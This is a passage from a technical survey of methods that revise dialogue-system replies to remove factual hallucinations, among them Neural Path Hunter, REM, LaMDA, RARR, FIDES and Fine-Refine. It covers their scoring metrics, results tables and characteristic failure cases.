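Here eᵢ₋₁ represents the name chosen for the previous gap, the square brackets join the two lists, and W is a set of learned weights that brings the result to the right length. The second title therefore depends on the first. The query takes the place of a relation in an incomplete triple, roughly (Roald Dahl, wrote, ?). The system scores every candidate in the neighbourhood as the missing part and inserts the one with the highest score.

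The revised reply says that Dahl also wrote *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. It keeps the opening "Yes he did" and the sentence structure, so it preserves the original reply very well. The third candidate on the list was *You Only Live Twice*. Dahl wrote the film's screenplay, but Ian Fleming wrote the novel, so inserting the title into a conversation about books would have misled the user even though a triple supports it.

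Dziri and colleagues trained the search by hiding the names in human replies and rewarding the system for scoring the true triple above 50 false ones. On new human replies, it ranked the right name first 73% of the time and in the top three 92% of the time. Without this contrastive training, it ranked the right name first only 2% of the time.

The critic is less reliable. Human annotators judged 83% of what it marked in 500 GPT-2 replies to be hallucinated, but it found only 61% of what they had marked. Training on random replacements may prepare it poorly for the errors models make. Das and colleagues found that GPT-2's wrong names were mostly similar to the right ones, such as Steven Spielberg for Christopher Nolan, and that these were the hardest for their classifiers to detect.

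Still, the system needs the critic. When Dziri and colleagues removed it and replaced every name, the replies scored worse than the unrevised drafts.

### How large the improvement was

Dziri and colleagues report a relative gain of 20.35% on FeQA, an automatic measure that Durmus, He and Diab (2020) designed for summaries. A program hides a name or phrase in the output and writes a question whose answer is the hidden text. A model then answers the question from the source, and the score is the word overlap between the two answers, averaged over the questions. For the Dahl draft, the question might be what else Dahl wrote. The draft's answer is *The Time Machine* and the source's might be *The BFG*, so the score is low. But a correct reply naming *James and the Giant Peach* could get the same low score, because the question has several right answers.

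People also judged 200 replies from each of three dialogue systems before and after revision. AdapterBot and GPT2-KE are two other systems built on GPT-2 or a closely related model.

| System | FeQA, before → after | Hallucinated, before → after | Fluent, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.5 → 29.0 | 97.5% → 56.5% | 92.5% → 88.5% |
| AdapterBot | 23.1 → 27.2 | 95.5% → 59.0% | 90.5% → 87.5% |
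| GPT2-KE | 19.5 → 26.2 | 97.0% → 58.5% | 91.5% → 86.0% |

The 20.35% gain matches the average of the three relative gains on FeQA, which range from 9% for GPT-2 to 34% for GPT2-KE. The workers' own replies scored only 33.3. The 39.98% improvement Dziri and colleagues report in human evaluation is also an average relative fall in hallucinated replies, so well over half of the revised replies still contained a hallucination.

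FeQA is weak evidence. Durmus and colleagues found correlations of 0.32 and 0.26 with human judgements on two sets of news summaries, better than the other measures they tried. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, found no significant correlation across 2,250 summaries after controlling for differences between systems and datasets. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) reports that such measures have too few questions to work with when given single sentences, which are common in conversation. When Ji and colleagues recalculated FeQA for GPT-2, Neural Path Hunter raised it only from 39.6 to 40.8, or 3%.

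The human evaluation is more convincing, although it covers only replies that the critic flagged and so leaves out the errors the critic missed. The annotators also saw the path behind each new name when they judged the revised replies, which gave those replies slightly more support than the drafts had.

Fluency fell by 3 to 5.5 percentage points. Nobody rated whether the revised replies still fitted the conversation, which matters because a new name can be correct and still be a poor answer to the user's question. Dziri and colleagues had collected such ratings in their study of word choice.

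### Errors that a new name cannot fix

Pagnoni and colleagues sort errors in summaries into seven types, and a wrong name is only one of them. In one of their examples, the US regulator approved an Ebola vaccine according to the source but rejected it according to the summary. The only error is the verb, and Neural Path Hunter, which replaces names, cannot change "rejected" to "approved". It could at most make such a sentence true by substituting the name of another vaccine, but then the sentence would be about a different vaccine.

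A year can be an entry in the graph, so the system could in principle change 1910 to 1890 in the tourist office's reply. It could not change "about four years old" to "24 years old", because no triple contains the bridge's age in 1914 and the system doesn't do arithmetic.

The right name may also lie outside the neighbourhood. In one example, a user asks for a book similar to *Thirteen Reasons Why*, and GPT-2 recommends *The Sea of Monsters* by John Green. Rick Riordan wrote *The Sea of Monsters*, but neither he nor his book is near *Thirteen Reasons Why* in the graph. The system replaces John Green with Jay Asher, who wrote *Thirteen Reasons Why*, so the reply still names the wrong author.

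The system replaces every name it removes, even when the whole claim should be deleted. In a conversation about the footballer Wayne Rooney, it replaced an incorrect name for his wife with the best match in the neighbourhood, producing the statement that he is "married to United Kingdom". Dziri and colleagues suggest labelling entries by type, which would rule out countries as spouses. Labels would not help when the neighbourhood contains no suitable person. In that case, the honest revision is to remove the claim or admit not knowing.

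A mistake in an earlier turn causes a different problem. In one OpenDialKG conversation, a worker praises *Romeo and Juliet*, and the other worker replies that Kylie Scott wrote it. Scott is a novelist with a book called *Play*, which probably explains the mistake. The first worker then asks whether she also wrote *Deep*, which she did. GPT-2 confirms this and adds *Richard III*, a sensible guess for the author of *Romeo and Juliet*. Neural Path Hunter changes *Richard III* to *Play*. The new reply is true of Scott, but it leaves the user believing that she wrote *Romeo and Juliet* and removes the detail that might have made the user suspicious.

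Das and colleagues had annotators look for hallucinations influenced by false names in earlier turns. The annotators found them in about 4% of all GPT-2 replies. With greedy decoding, these made up nearly a fifth of the hallucinated replies.

### REM, which rewrites the whole reply

*Post-hoc Utterance Refining Method by Entity Mining for Faithful Knowledge Grounded Conversations* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2023) describes REM, a system that can rewrite a whole reply instead of replacing only its names. REM uses ordinary text as its source. It scores each draft with DAE, an automatic measure of whether the source supports the grammatical links between the words of a reply. If the score is below 0.5, a language model writes a new reply. Jang and colleagues trained this model to label the names in the source and, at the same time, to produce the human reply from the source and a machine's draft.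 They expected the labelling to make the model use those names in its replies.

| Problem in the draft | Neural Path Hunter | REM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | Replaces it if the critic marks it | Can correct it if the reply scores below 0.5 |
| Wrong verb or calculated number | Leaves it | Can correct it |
| Claim that should go | Leaves it or inserts another name | Can drop it |
| False claim in an earlier turn | Leaves it | Leaves it |

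For instance, REM rewrote a draft that claimed several visits to Qatar, replacing that claim with facts about the country's early settlement. But because one score covers the whole reply, a single false detail in a mostly supported reply can go unrevised.

REM raised the average DAE score from 0.60 to 0.83 on conversations about landmarks, from 0.26 to 0.40 on conversations about films, and from 0.84 to 0.87 on Wizard of Wikipedia. This evidence is partly circular, because REM also uses the DAE score to choose which drafts to rewrite. People preferred the rewritten replies in most comparisons, for both fluency and faithfulness, but some of the original drafts were incoherent, such as "National for Per Arts in opened 2007".

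Removing the name-labelling task lowered the score on landmarks only from 0.83 to 0.82, so nearly all of the gain came from rewriting with the source available. Names mattered more when Jang and colleagues used ChatGPT for the rewriting. Telling it to extract the important names first raised the score on films from 0.36 to 0.57.

REM's freedom to rewrite means it preserves less of the draft. One draft only asked what the user thought of a film, but the rewritten version said "I really liked it" and praised Lindsay Lohan's performance. Dziri and colleagues later had workers remove opinions of this kind from Wizard of Wikipedia.

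REM is also less suited than Neural Path Hunter to keeping a reply coherent. Neural Path Hunter uses up to three earlier turns to choose a name. REM's rewriting model computes p(ũ | k, û), the probability of a new reply ũ given the source k and the draft û, and does not take the transcript as input. In one conversation, the user has never heard of the band Tears for Fears and asks what their singles were. The draft begins "I'm not sure" and then discusses the influences on new wave music. REM replaces it with an account of where and when the band formed, which the source supports. The new reply names no singles and drops the draft's admission of uncertainty.

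## LaMDA and RARR, which search the web and rewrite a finished reply

Neural Path Hunter and REM both receive a source that fits the conversation. An assistant that people can ask about anything has to find its own source. It can use the conversation to decide what to search for before it writes, or it can write a draft and then search for evidence about the draft's claims. Two systems from 2022 search after a draft exists: LaMDA, a dialogue system from Google, and RARR, a program that can revise text from any language model.

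### Searching before and after writing

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, tested systems that search Wikipedia before replying. A retrieval program converts the conversation and every Wikipedia passage into lists of numbers, then picks the passages that best match the conversation. A language model reads the conversation and those passages, then writes the reply. They trained the systems on the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset.

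Members of the researchers' own laboratory judged 100 replies from each system, on topics absent from the training data. BART, a language model used without retrieval, made a factual mistake in 68.2% of its replies. With retrieval, the rate was 7.9% to 21.5%, depending on the design. When a user praised the French footballer Thierry Henry, BART replied that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. A version with retrieval gave the right year, 1977, and the right country. Most versions with retrieval were somewhat less engaging than BART alone.

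The most accurate design made mistakes more often when it read more passages, in 7.9% of its replies with five passages and 19.8% with 25. Deciding what to search for is harder in a conversation than for a single question. Searching with only the latest turn gave worse results than searching with the whole conversation, presumably because a message like "Which one is your favourite?" doesn't name its topic.

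A draft shows exactly which claims need evidence, so a search done after drafting can target them. A model that searches before writing may find a good article on the Forth Bridge that doesn't mention the designers, and then name them from memory. It can also stray from what it reads, as much newer models with web search often did in HalluHard. The two approaches can be combined, and Shuster and colleagues also describe a version that searches, writes a draft, searches again with the draft and writes a second reply.

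### How LaMDA rewrites its drafts

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) uses one model, with 137 billion parameters in its largest version, for both the draft and the revision. After drafting a reply, the model writes a query based on the conversation and the draft. The query goes to a search engine, a calculator and a translator, which return any results they find. The model then writes either another query or the final reply, and the first word of its output determines whether the text goes to the tools or to the user. For example, when a draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31 and the search returns 35, the model changes the age to 35 in the final reply.

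LaMDA learned to do this from online workers, who read its replies, looked up the claims with the same tools and rewrote the replies, adding links where they had used a web page. Thoppilan and colleagues collected about 40,000 turns in this way. They say they put the search after the draft so that they could train the model to use sources without losing what it had gained from earlier training in safety and conversation.

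The workers did not have to check common knowledge or claims about LaMDA's persona, such as that it had baked three cakes last week. Dziri and colleagues would count the claim about the cakes as a hallucination. One LaMDA reply gives the time it usually ferments its own pickles and links to a recipe, which makes an invented experience look documented.

LaMDA's revisions can remove more from a reply than its false claims. When one of the researchers asked what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures, the draft reply praised them, expressed a preference for her later work and added that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. That is hardly possible, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. Two searches found no connection between them, but did show that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before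 she took up sculpture. The final reply omits the claim about Miró, calls her life inspiring and mentions the flower arrangement, but it no longer gives the opinion of the sculptures that the researcher had asked for.

Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA on 784 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia. Three workers checked each reply for factual claims and looked for a known source that supported them. "Groundedness" is the share of replies with factual claims that had such a source. The table gives the results for the largest model.

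| Stage of training | Groundedness | Supported replies, as a share of all replies | Unsupported replies, as a share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of the special training | 57.9% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| After training for safety and quality | 67.9% | 50.5% | 23.9% |
| With search and rewriting | 73.2% | 62.3% | 22.8% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. With search, supported replies made up 62.3% of all replies and 73.2% of replies with a factual claim. So 85.1% of all replies contained a factual claim, and 22.8% contained one without full support.

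Roughly two-thirds of LaMDA's rise in groundedness came before the model could search. Search and rewriting added 5.3 points, which is close to what chance could produce with this many replies. They mainly increased the number of replies that contained facts, and nearly all of those additional replies had support. This helps someone who wants information, but a user would still meet an unsupported claim almost as often as before. LaMDA also gave a link in only 65% of the replies that needed one, and people who could use the same search tools did much better than the model.

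Search also did not keep LaMDA consistent from turn to turn. A user asked when the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon, and LaMDA replied, with a link, that there was no evidence he ever did. It denied the landing again when the user repeated the question, then remarked that people can collect things in space. When the user asked what Gagarin had collected, LaMDA said he had brought back rock samples from the moon. The model's input includes the earlier turns when it revises, but the workers had taught it to check a draft against search results, not against its own previous replies.

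### How RARR revises a reply

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, separate revision from writing, so their program can revise text from any model. It uses PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They gave PaLM a few worked examples of each step instead of training it for the task.

PaLM first generates a list of questions that would test the reply. It does this three times, and the program combines the lists. For a conversation, the prompt also includes the earlier turns and an instruction to check only the latest reply. In one worked example, the context introduces the song "Time of My Life", and the reply says only that Michael Lloyd produced "the song" in "the same year". The questions name the song in full, so a search engine can use them.

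The program then runs each question through Google Search, takes five pages and cuts them into passages of four sentences. Another model selects the passage most relevant to the question. PaLM works out the answers implied by the reply and by the passage, and checks whether the two agree. If they do, the reply stays as it is. Otherwise, PaLM identifies the wrong part and rewrites the reply with as few changes as possible. The program rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the reply. Each edit starts from the result of the previous one.

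Finally, the program selects up to five passages as an evidence report for the reader. It chooses the set A that maximises

Cover(A) = Σᵢ max relevance(qᵢ, e), taking the maximum over the passages e in A

where qᵢ is the i-th question. Only the best passage for each question counts, so a second passage that covers the same point adds nothing.

The questions that PaLM writes matter much more in conversation than elsewhere. Gao and colleagues tried searching with the reply's own sentences instead. On passages that answered a single question, an automatic measure of attribution still rose from 49.1% to 52.1%. On conversational replies, it rose only from 19.0% to 19.6%, compared with a rise from 18.8% to 29.4% with PaLM's questions. A sentence such as "It opened in 1910" is a poor search query because it doesn't name what opened.

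Questions are also more neutral search queries than the draft's own sentences. For a draft claiming that California produces the most peaches, searching for the sentence itself found an article that repeated the claim. Searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that put South Carolina first. A neutral question can find pages that disagree with the draft, but those pages may be wrong.

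The agreement check prevents needless edits. Without it, PaLM changed a statement that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The new version said that ballast water from ships had brought it. PaLM made this change because the retrieved passage described ballast water as a major route for foreign marine species, even though the passage didn't mention this starfish.

### Scoring a revision

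Gao and colleagues measure both attribution and preservation because either is easy to achieve alone. A program could score perfectly on attribution by replacing every reply with a copied web page, or on preservation by changing nothing.

Let x be the original reply, y the revised one, A the evidence report and n the number of sentences in y. Attribution is

Attr(y, A) = (1/n) × Σᵢ AIS(sᵢ, A)

where AIS(sᵢ, A) is 1 if a human rater judges that the evidence fully supports sentence i, and 0 otherwise. This applies Rashkin and colleagues' test to one sentence at a time. During development, a model that estimates whether a passage implies a sentence took the rater's place, which gives the automatic measure.

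Preservation has two parts. Pres_intent is 1 if a rater judges that the revision completely keeps the intent of the original, and 0 otherwise. The other part compares the wording:

Pres_Lev(x, y) = max(1 − Lev(x, y) ÷ length(x), 0)

Lev(x, y) is the edit distance, the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn x into y. The combined score is

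Pres_comb = Pres_intent × Pres_Lev

and the overall score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × Attr × Pres_comb ÷ (Attr + Pres_comb)

Suppose the tourist office's chatbot drafts "It carries trains across the Firth of Forth. It opened in 1910." The draft has 63 characters, and the evidence report contains the passage with the date 1890. Changing 1910 to 1890 replaces two characters, so Pres_Lev is 1 − 2/63, or 0.968.

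| Revision | Attr | Pres_intent | Pres_Lev | Pres_comb | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 1910 becomes 1890 | 1 | 1 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.984 |
| Delete the second sentence | 1 | 0 | 0.698 | 0 | 0 |

The intent scores match the instructions Gao and colleagues gave raters, which were to ignore differences in factual detail and compare the kind and amount of information. A new date therefore keeps the intent, while a missing sentence probably does not. As a result, leaving the false date scores far better than deleting it, which is a strange ranking for a measure of how well a program removes unsupported claims.

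The attribution score also penalises ordinary conversation. If the corrected reply began with "Hello!", attribution would fall from 1 to 0.667, because no web page supports a greeting. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give "I agree" as an example.

### Single answers and conversational replies

To test revision in conversations, Gao and colleagues used QReCC, a dataset introduced in *Open-Domain Question Answering Goes Conversational via Question Rewriting* (Anantha, Vakulenko and colleagues, 2020). It has about 14,000 conversations with 80,000 question-answer pairs, and the task is to find the answers in ten million web pages. Many of the questions make sense only in context (*A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems*, 2025). LaMDA answered the last question in each conversation, and the systems under test revised its answer. For comparison,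 PaLM wrote short passages answering standalone questions from the Natural Questions collection. Each test used 150 texts.

Gao and colleagues compared RARR with LaMDA's own search and rewriting steps and with EFEC, a system from *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (2021). EFEC is a much smaller model that reads a claim with the evidence and writes a corrected claim. It was trained on single sentences into which people had deliberately put errors, which may not resemble the errors in real documents. The researchers gave EFEC the evidence RARR had found, so the two differed only in how they edited.

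| Text | Revised by | Attribution, before → after | Intent kept | Combined preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% | 83.1% | 57.0% |
| Single answers | EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| Single answers | LaMDA | 18.3% → 30.4% | 26.0% | 21.1% | 24.9% |
| Conversational replies | RARR | 13.2% → 28.3% | 95.6% | 78.1% | 41.5% |
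| Conversational replies | EFEC | 13.2% → 48.7% | 39.7% | 23.7% | 31.9% |
| Conversational replies | LaMDA | 16.0% → 27.1% | 21.3% | 12.0% | 16.6% |

Before revision, the conversational replies had much lower attribution than the single answers. The two sets were written by different models, but that explains little of the gap. When OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote both, automatically measured attribution was 48.3% for single answers and 26.4% for conversational replies.

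Several features of conversation could lower the score. Pronouns make it harder to find the right page and to recognise that a passage supports the sentence. Later questions tend to be narrower, as in HalluHard. Greetings and opinions count as unsupported. Some of the difference may come from how researchers assembled QReCC. According to *CONQRR* (2021), about 63,000 of its question pairs reuse questions from an older dataset, and some of those conversations open with a question that is unclear without a topic given only in the older dataset. A low score therefore shows only that the passages in the evidence report did not support most of what LaMDA wrote, not that LaMDA invented it.

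RARR more than doubled attribution on the conversational replies, raising it by 15 points, compared with 8 on the single answers. With GPT-3's text, the single answers gained more, so I would not conclude that revision works better in conversation.

On the automatic measure, attribution rose by only 4.7 points for GPT-3's conversational replies and by 8.9 for its single answers. After RARR revised LaMDA's replies, more than 70% of the sentences still lacked support.

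EFEC did far better on attribution in conversation, reaching 48.7%, but it kept the intent of only 39.7% of the replies. It tends to condense a text into one sentence or drop the later sentences, and a single sentence is easier to support than several. For example, one passage names the leader of an Indian pay commission and says that the commission began in 2014 and reported in 2016. RARR correctly changes 2016 to 2015, while EFEC keeps only the fact that the commission began in 2014. Such shortening does less damage to conversational replies because they are often short already.

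LaMDA kept the intent of only 21.3% of its own drafts, but the comparison is unfair because Thoppilan and colleagues trained it to produce good replies, not to stay close to a draft. The user doesn't see the draft, and a conversation usually allows several good replies. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a dialogue system may reasonably give up some preservation for better attribution.

The final reply must still respond to the user, and the reply about Gascoigne's flower arrangement only partly does. Gao and colleagues measured whether RARR's revisions answered the question for single answers, but not for conversational replies. PaLM could extract the right short answer from the single answers about 5% more often after revision.

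Full attribution also doesn't require heavy rewriting. The researchers edited 30 of the single answers by hand until the evidence supported everything in them, and the edited answers still scored 88% for preservation. The harmonic mean of attribution and preservation was 93.6%, compared with 57.0% for RARR.

### Edits that leave a reply wrong

Some of RARR's edits introduce errors because the evidence is misleading. One draft correctly said that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. The search found a page advertising the series on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and PaLM replaced NBC with MeTV, making the sentence false. Attribution alone doesn't reliably catch this kind of mistake. Gao and colleagues also count a claim as supported if one source backs it, even if another contradicts it.

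RARR more often leaves unsupported claims unchanged. It edits only when a passage disagrees with the reply, so if the search finds nothing useful about a claim, the claim stays. This keeps true statements that are hard to find online, such as the names of the Forth Bridge's designers in the tourist office's reply, but it would keep an invented name too. RARR can therefore correct intrinsic hallucinations but tends to keep extrinsic ones.

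The limit on the size of an edit has a similar effect. Some explanations that Gao and colleagues tested were based entirely on a false premise and needed a complete rewrite, which the limit forbids. The limit is especially tight for short replies. An edit to the 63-character reply about the bridge can change at most 31 characters.

RARR can also correct a fact without correcting the conclusion drawn from it. When asked whether the cartoon character Homer Simpson needs both hands to count to five, PaLM answered that he has five fingers and two hands, and therefore needs only one hand. RARR found an article saying that he has four fingers and changed the 5 to a 4. It kept the conclusion that one hand is enough, which introduced a contradiction that was not in the draft.

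The scores can reward this edit because it may give one more sentence support while changing only one character. An editor who also rewrote the conclusion would get a lower preservation score. On the set of reasoning questions that includes this one, RARR raised attribution from 24.5% to 31.5%, but PaLM's answers based on the revised texts were slightly less accurate than before.

One of the worked examples that Gao and colleagues gave PaLM has the same fault. In the original text, the company Phoenix Mills dates from 1854 and has a history of over 160 years. The example's correction changes the year to 1905 but keeps the 160 years, although a company founded in 1905 would have been about 117 years old in 2022. This may have taught PaLM to ignore how a correction affects the rest of the text, but nobody tested that. The examples used for conversations don't include this one.

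In a conversation, the dependent claim may be in a different turn. RARR checks only the latest reply, so it could correct the bridge's age in the chatbot's second reply but has no step for withdrawing the date given in the first. The tests on QReCC could not reveal this problem because they ended with the revised reply and raters did not assess whether earlier turns needed correcting.

### Searching with smaller claims

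In *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the questions RARR generates often miss facts or focus on irrelevant ones. For an answer about how dangerous Mount Rainier is, one generated question was how tall it is. Their system, FIDES, splits an answer into sentences, replaces pronouns with the names they stand for, and divides each sentence into smaller facts. It searches with those facts instead of questions. It then combines the passages for each sentence, since a sentence with two facts may need two sources.

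Yan and colleagues compared FIDES with RARR on six sets of questions, using 150 questions from each. They kept RARR's automatic attribution measure and added precision, the share of the retrieved text that comes from passages supporting at least one sentence. Their main score is the harmonic mean of the two, from 0 to 1. FIDES beat RARR by an average of 0.191 with GPT-3.5, 0.14 with Gemini, 0.13 with Llama 2 and 0.136 with Llama 3. On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, FIDES scored 0.714 and RARR scored 0.534.

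Most of the improvement came from finding and combining evidence. On those same questions, attribution before editing was 0.665 for FIDES and 0.508 for RARR. Editing added 0.016 for FIDES and 0.048 for RARR. When Yan and colleagues went back to using questions instead of the smaller facts but still combined the passages, the main score fell from 0.714 to 0.602, which was higher than RARR's.

Editing remained unreliable even with a better search. Yan and colleagues report "abnormal editing" at rates of 43.75% for GPT-3.5, 35% for Gemini and Llama 2, and 20% for Llama 3. The term refers to results in which a score fell after editing, so these percentages probably describe test results, not individual edits.

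FIDES has no equivalent of RARR's preservation score, so its results don't show how much of each original answer it kept. Its tests also included no conversations. On Natural Questions, replacing pronouns only slightly improved attribution (from 0.666 to 0.681) and precision (from 0.714 to 0.751). It would probably matter more in dialogue, where the name a pronoun stands for may be several turns back. Fine-Refine, a later system, checks dialogue replies one claim at a time.

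## Fine-Refine, which checks a reply one claim at a time

*Fine-Refine* (Chen, Gan and Purver, 2026) applies an approach like that of FIDES to conversation. A language model drafts a reply, splits it into atomic claims and checks each claim against Wikipedia. It then rewrites the reply using the results, and repeats the process up to three times.

In one Fine-Refine example, a user asks which teams took part in the 2012 Campeonato Baiano, the football championship of the Brazilian state of Bahia. The draft reply says there were 16 teams and names three: Bahia, Cuiabá Esporte Clube and Esporte Clube Bahia. The model splits this into four claims, one about the number and one about each team. A search shows that Cuiabá is based in a different state, Mato Grosso. The rewritten reply keeps the number and names only Bahia. This also removes a repetition, because Bahia and Esporte Clube Bahia are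 the same club, but it leaves the user, who asked which teams took part, with only one name.

Feedback that only marked the reply as false would not have shown whether the error was Cuiabá or the number 16, so the model might have changed the wrong part. An earlier paper, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), gives some evidence that vague criticism is less useful. In its method, one model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, with no further training. ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific criticism and 31.2 with general criticism when reversing the sentiment of a text. The difference was much smaller for making computer code faster, where the scores were 27.5 and 26.0.

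Self-Refine also made conversation more appealing. GPT-4's revised replies were preferred to its first drafts in 74.6% of comparisons, but these comparisons did not measure accuracy. In one case, the method turned a vague reply about table tennis into a more engaging one that says the sport needs quick reflexes and good hand-eye coordination, which adds claims that need checking. Self-Refine brought almost no gain on mathematics problems, because ChatGPT's feedback identified no errors in 94% of cases. Fine-Refine instead bases its feedback on outside evidence.

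### Searching with the transcript

Fine-Refine splits a reply into claims without using the earlier turns, so it cannot always replace a pronoun with a name. A claim such as "It opened in 1910" may keep its pronoun. Fine-Refine therefore searches Wikipedia using the transcript and the claim together, and keeps the four best-matching passages.

In *DialFact*, Gupta and colleagues measured how much the conversation helps in checking a claim. When they searched with the claim alone, a retrieval model found a document with the right evidence 44.7% of the time. Adding context from the conversation raised this to 58.8%, and raised the rate for a method that looks up names in Wikipedia from 60.8% to 75.0%. The conversation helped much less when the model already had the right passages. Their best model then labelled 69.2% of claims correctly with the conversation and 68.1% without it.

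Another option is to rewrite the claim before searching. *BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) replaces informal wording and pronouns, then uses a consistency check to decide whether to accept the rewritten claim. The check is important because a wrong name would make the search retrieve the wrong article. Searching with the transcript avoids that risk, but a long conversation may contain many names unrelated to the claim.

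After the search, the model reasons step by step and labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Fine-Refine passes on only the label, because the reasoning would make the feedback longer and could introduce errors.

Each claim also gets a fluency score, which is meant to stop factual corrections from making the reply clumsy. The score uses perplexity, a number that is low when a language model (here GPT-2) finds each word easy to predict from the words before it. If qᵢ is the perplexity of claim i, its fluency score is

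eᵢ = 1 − (qᵢ − min q) ÷ (max q − min q + ε)

where the minimum and maximum are taken over all the claims in the reply, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The most predictable claim always scores 1 and the least predictable close to 0, even if both read perfectly well. The score also applies to the wording of the separate claims, which the user never sees. Leaving it out made little difference. After one round, the ratings for naturalness changed by less than 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 3.

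### Results on two sets of conversations

Chen and colleagues tested the method with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, all small open models. They used 1,111 turns from HybriDialogue, in which people ask a series of questions to find information, and 1,973 from OpenDialKG, where Neural Path Hunter had replaced wrong names.

Their main measure comes from *Improving Factuality for Dialogue Response Generation via Graph-Based Augmentation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2025). If S claims are supported and R are refuted, then

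fact score = 100 × S ÷ (S + R)

The score ignores claims for which there is too little information to check. A model could therefore raise its score by replacing a false claim with an uncheckable one, so the researchers also report the share of uncheckable claims. A judge model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, rates whether the reply is a valid continuation of the conversation and whether a person would naturally say it. Both ratings use 1-to-3 scales from *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020).

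These results are for Qwen3-8B on HybriDialogue. The supported and refuted shares are calculated from the other figures, assuming the researchers pooled all the claims.

| Version of the reply | Fact score | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Fits the context | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 73.22 | 33.5% | 12.2% | 54.3% | 2.878 | 2.933 |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 75.66 | 28.8% | 9.3% | 62.0% | 2.875 | 2.868 |
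| Fine-Refine, one round | 79.39 | 39.6% | 10.3% | 50.1% | 2.842 | 2.881 |
| Fine-Refine, two rounds | 80.74 | 40.8% | 9.7% | 49.4% | 2.820 | 2.844 |
| Fine-Refine, three rounds | 80.85 | 41.7% | 9.9% | 48.4% | 2.810 | 2.835 |

The fact score rose by 7.63 points, 6.17 of them in the first round. The share of refuted claims fell only from about 12% to 10%, so most of the improvement came from a larger share of supported claims. LaMDA's searches had similarly mainly added supported facts.

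After three rounds, about 48% of the claims still lacked enough information. This category includes opinions and questions as well as invented details and true facts that the search missed. An invented football club counts the same as "I love that film", though only the invented club is likely to mislead anyone. A lower percentage is not always better, because a model could reduce it by dropping friendly remarks.

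The gains varied by model. On HybriDialogue, Llama's fact score rose by 6.15 points and Mistral's by 3.21. On OpenDialKG, Llama and Qwen3 gained just under four points each, but Mistral gained only 0.02, and its naturalness rating fell from 2.914 to 2.627. Chen and colleagues call the loss of quality small and acceptable, which is fair for Qwen3 but not for Mistral on OpenDialKG. They also don't report how much of each draft survived revision, which Gao and colleagues measured with edit distance.

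Fine-Refine mostly scored higher than G-Retriever and Self-RAG, two systems that retrieve evidence before or during writing, but both use the older Llama 2. Self-RAG scored 79.74 on HybriDialogue, the same as Llama 3.1's drafts before revision, so Fine-Refine's newer models probably account for much of the difference.

Self-Refine is a closer comparison, because Chen and colleagues gave it the same fact-checker and passages, but with one judgement for the whole reply. It scored about five points below Fine-Refine with Qwen3 on HybriDialogue. But something went wrong in its first round, when its replies scored 1.036 for fitting the context, almost the lowest possible rating. Perhaps Qwen3 returned its criticism instead of a reply. The rating recovered to 2.854 in the second round, but because of this failure, the result may not show what checking whole replies can achieve.

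The researchers also tested Fine-Refine with feedback on the whole reply instead of on each claim. After one round, Qwen3 scored 74.36 with whole-reply feedback and 79.39 with feedback on each claim. Splitting may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers contrast the whole-reply version with variants "that incorporate factual verification", so it may not have checked facts at all. Splitting a reply into claims probably does help, since an editor needs to know which part is wrong, but these experiments don't establish by how much.

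### How reliably models check a claim

In *FineDialFact*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the checking step separately. They collected 1,000 atomic claims from HybriDialogue and OpenDialKG conversations, some from replies by people and some from replies by language models. Two annotators labelled each claim using only evidence from Wikipedia, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators judged 381 claims supported, 97 refuted and 522 lacking enough information to verify.

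The test included two of the models that check their own drafts in Fine-Refine. This table gives the percentage of claims each labelled correctly when reasoning step by step. GPT-4o was also given worked examples.

| Checker | HybriDialogue | OpenDialKG |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62.8% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.4% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 89.0% |
| Always answering "not enough information" | 52.8% | 51.6% |

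On HybriDialogue, Mistral's labels were only ten percentage points better than those of a program that always gives the same label. Fine-Refine uses Mistral's labels to decide what to change, so some of its edits must be based on wrong ones.

The best F1 score on HybriDialogue was 0.75, or 0.74 in the published version of *FineDialFact* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). F1 combines the share of a label's cases that a model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. The two annotators initially agreed on only 78% of the HybriDialogue claims, so some of the remaining errors reflect doubtful cases, and the score doesn't mean that GPT-4o was much worse than a person.

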